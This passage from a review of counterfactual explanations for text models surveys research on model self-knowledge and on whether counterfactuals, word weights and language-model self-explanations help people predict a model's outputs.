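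A successful edit can also leave a fault hidden, as replacing "great" with "awful" did in the toy model. A failed edit is worse for a user who doesn't check it. Mayne and colleagues imagine a model telling a doctor that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. If the model would still predict a high risk at 110, its explanation is false.

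### Do models have privileged knowledge of themselves?

A model has privileged self-knowledge if it can use information about its own workings that is unavailable to an outside observer. Researchers usually test for this by comparing the model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

Results conflict for models without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports no such advantage when models directly predicted their own behaviour. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did (0.24). Averaging favours the other models because it reduces random error,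 but models' predictions also matched their own behaviour barely better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

Training can produce a larger advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed. Its predictions were exactly right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Llama 3.1 8B reached 58.1% after training on the same task. Qwen also did better than Llama at predicting the effect of changes to Qwen's internal activations, by 64.0% to 54.1%.

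Part of this advantage may not require insight into how the model reached its answer. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen can simply answer the question, whereas Llama might answer it differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection, that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. One of Li and colleagues' own results fits this objection. After training to describe Llama 3.1 8B's internal features, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2.

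Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints had affected its original answers and to keep giving those same answers, but its behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it was trained only on explanations of the old. Copying internal activations from one run to another also tended to shift its answers and explanations in the same direction (correlation 0.89). The explanations therefore seem to reuse some of the computation that produces the answers. However, each model learned to explain only one narrow task, and the effect disappeared when the model was not also trained to keep its answers the same.

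Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied more varied behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* and found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. They had an AI agent look for unexpected replies to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did after training on the same examples.

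## Whether counterfactuals help people predict a model

Simulatability tests measure whether explanations help people understand a model, which a flip rate can't show because it only measures how often an edit changes the model's output. In these tests, people see explanations of a model's outputs and then predict its outputs on other inputs. If they predict better than they would have without the explanations, they have learned something about the model.

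Suppose a reader learns that the toy model's output for "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun" becomes negative when "awful" replaces the first "great". This reader will probably predict "positive" for "A great cast on a Tuesday" and be wrong. Someone who had seen the "Tuesday" swap would probably get it right. The "awful" edit is more useful for predicting the output for "An awful cast", but most people could guess that answer without any explanation. The result of a test therefore depends on the questions as well as the explanations.

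### Tests that give the answer away

In a forward simulation test, people study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see one input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many study designs let people score well without understanding the model. Three earlier studies asked people to predict the model's outputs on the same examples that the explanations covered. LIME reveals the answer because it displays an estimate of the model's probability. A counterfactual also reveals it when there are only two labels, since an edit that changes the output to negative implies that the original output was positive.

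If the model is usually right, people can also predict its outputs well by giving the correct answer to each question. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing examples so that the model was wrong on half of them. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits left the output unchanged, so always predicting a change would be right only half the time. They also required a prediction for every input. If people can skip hard inputs, the test favours explanations that cover only a few cases.

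Another risk with counterfactual explanations is that the edit in the question closely resembles the edit in the explanation. Hase and Bansal chose the edits for their questions at random, which makes this unlikely.

### Word weights, sufficient words and counterfactuals compared

Hase and Bansal's study is still the closest to a direct comparison of highlighted words, sufficient words and counterfactuals. In it, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000.

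Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or table entries with their weights.
- Anchors gave words or entries that make the prediction very likely to stay the same, much like a minimal sufficient input.
- The counterfactual method sampled 10,000 variations of the input and picked the one with the fewest edits among those that changed the output. It displayed the edits one at a time, with the model's score after each.
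- The prototype method showed a similar example. It explained a separate network that bases its decisions on such similarities.
- The combined version included all four.

The students made predictions before seeing any explanations and again afterwards. Their average accuracy beforehand was 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on incomes. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

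| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Counterfactual | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's result on incomes is statistically significant, and it is not very strong evidence. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this extreme about 13% of the time. The margins of error are also wide. On film reviews, the counterfactuals could have lowered accuracy by as much as 15 points or raised it by as much as 11. Practice may also account for part of any gain, because no group made a second attempt without explanations.

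The study did not fairly test readable counterfactuals, because the edits were often odd. For the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", the counterfactual was "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". The students then had to predict the output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The output changed to negative, but only 7 of 13 predictions were right after the students had seen the explanations. It was hard to tell whether the two edited sentences were alike in any way that affected the network's output.

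Anchors had identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive output, but this didn't help predict the output once "teary" had replaced it. All minimal sufficient inputs have this limitation, because they don't show what the model outputs when their words are gone.

LIME's weights were more informative for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network labelled positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words with positive weights, and the output stayed positive. Among students who saw either LIME or prototype explanations, five of six predictions were correct after seeing them, compared with three of six before.

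People sometimes misinterpret highlighted words, however. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that irrelevant features such as a word's length affected how important people thought it was, even though the highlighting showed its importance directly. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the marking of neighbouring words also affected these judgements. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were random.

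People's ratings of explanations may not show which ones help them predict a model. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, from 1 to 7. On film reviews, LIME averaged 4.8 and the counterfactuals 3.9. But there was no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation higher.

### Edits that surprise people

In the Polyjuice paper, Wu and colleagues asked what counterfactuals could add for people who already had a heatmap. They recruited 13 graduate students who had experience with explanation methods. In each round, a student saw a pair of questions, a classifier's prediction of whether they were duplicates, and a SHAP score for each word. The student then wrote up to ten edits, six on average, and saw the classifier's output for each.

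Finally, the student predicted the outputs for six new edits, two from each of these sources:

- Polyjuice edits chosen at random
- edits by two other graduate students, who tried to find outputs that the SHAP scores would not lead people to expect
- Polyjuice edits that a program selected for the same purpose

The students were wrong about 45% of the program's selections, with a margin of 6 points, so they did little better than guessing. They made fewer mistakes on the other two sets.

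One pair was "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", which the classifier labeled as duplicates with 98.2% confidence. "Friend" had a low score in the second question, but replacing it with "woman" changed the output. "In depression" had high scores, but replacing it with "suicidal" did not change the output.

This is good evidence that word scores and a few experiments can leave people with large gaps in their understanding. It doesn't show that counterfactuals fill those gaps, because the selected edits were used as test questions, not as explanations. To test that, the researchers would have had to show the students the outputs and then question them on further edits. The program also chose edits that contradicted the scores, so a high error rate was likely.

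The students' own edits may explain some of the gaps. In 84% of these edits, the student changed a word whose score was in the top 15%, so the students learned little about the other words. One student replaced "help" with "play with", saw the output change, and wrongly assumed that replacing "help" with "find" would also change it.

### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

More recent studies examine chatbots that explain their answers in prose. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers to altered questions. The explanations were either step-by-step reasoning or a justification of the answer, not counterfactuals.

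The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups. Others came from specific changes to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some", adding facts or reversing an assumption.

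| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity or strength changed | 82% | 84% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is only six more correct predictions. The overall gain of two points could easily be due to chance, and some of it may have come from a second attempt. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and explanations that raise confidence this much while barely improving accuracy could do harm.

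The participants' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned free school lunches before a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Participants did worse when the explanation contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

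#### Language models in place of readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors. The results can vary widely. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 points for GPT-4.1.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer "yes" or "no", but the language models could abstain, which counted as a wrong answer. In one comparison, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy from 48% to 81%, mostly because it abstained less often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

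A language model may also be able to predict another model's answer by working out the answer itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can make their predictions without using the explanations at all.

*Would this change your answer?* used five language models as predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations by models without special training didn't improve the predictions. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often false. This is a reason to check such claims, but it doesn't show how people would have reacted to them.

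### Does a contrast help or mislead?

Studies with people, mostly on data other than text, give mixed support to the usual argument for counterfactuals, which is that people understand contrasts easily. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reviews a study in which "what if" explanations helped people predict and diagnose a system's behaviour more than no explanation did, but not appreciably more than other kinds of explanation. In another study, people found it harder to say whether a change would alter a recommendation than to predict the recommendation itself. According to the review, many of these studies were small or lacked a control group. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) suggests that people's expertise and the way researchers present the task may matter more than whether the explanation is a counterfactual.

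A contrast can also mislead, because one changed output is compatible with many rules. The toy model ignores "not", but someone who sees it react to "awful" might conclude that it understands criticism and wrongly expect "not a great cast" to lower the score. The student who generalised from "play with" to "find" made this kind of mistake. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what users want from explanations, one participant worried that a counterfactual would make them "remember the wrong thing". These are only individual cases, and nobody has measured how often a single edit leads people to a false rule.

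Showing several edits, including some that leave the output unchanged, might prevent such mistakes. Wu and colleagues recommend showing a heatmap alongside a few surprising counterfactuals, which seems sensible. More information doesn't always help, though. Hase and Bansal's combination of a counterfactual, a heatmap and two other explanations had no clear effect.

### The best edit depends on the reader's aim

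In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025) argue that no single kind of counterfactual suits everyone. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan needs a realistic change that they can make, such as paying off a debt. Someone studying how the bank's model treats ordinary applicants also needs realistic edits, including changes that no applicant could make. If a $10,000 raise would secure the loan, but so would a $1,000 raise with a change of gender, the pair reveals a possible bias. A security engineer should not limit the search to realistic edits, because attackers don't limit themselves to realistic inputs.

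They support this with argument rather than a user study, but research on preferences is consistent with it. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for smart environments, found that people's choice between causal and counterfactual explanations depended on the situation. The causal ones were simpler to read, while the counterfactuals suggested what to do. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) found that 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual closest to the original in only 63.81% of cases, so the smallest measured change may not be the easiest one to make.

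Automatic measures don't capture these preferences well. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The study was only large enough to detect strong correlations, and it measured people's opinions of the explanations rather than what they learned from them.

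Readable edits can help developers as well as users, though developers may also need unnatural ones. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' reasoning implies that a developer who wants to know how the toy model treats ordinary reviews should prefer "A great cast on a Tuesday" to "A Tuesday cast", because unrealistic edits could hide the important biases among irrelevant ones. But a developer who doesn't yet suspect "Tuesday" may first need an unrestricted search such as HotFlip's to find it, and then a readable edit to test it.

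Nobody appears to have tested this division of labour on people. Feng and colleagues measured how well people could answer reduced questions, but not whether seeing the reductions helped them predict the model. A test would compare fluent counterfactuals, HotFlip swaps, reduced inputs and heatmaps as explanations of the same text model. A control group would see the examples again without explanations. Participants would then predict the model's outputs for ordinary texts and for texts containing a spurious cue that the researchers had planted in the model's training data.
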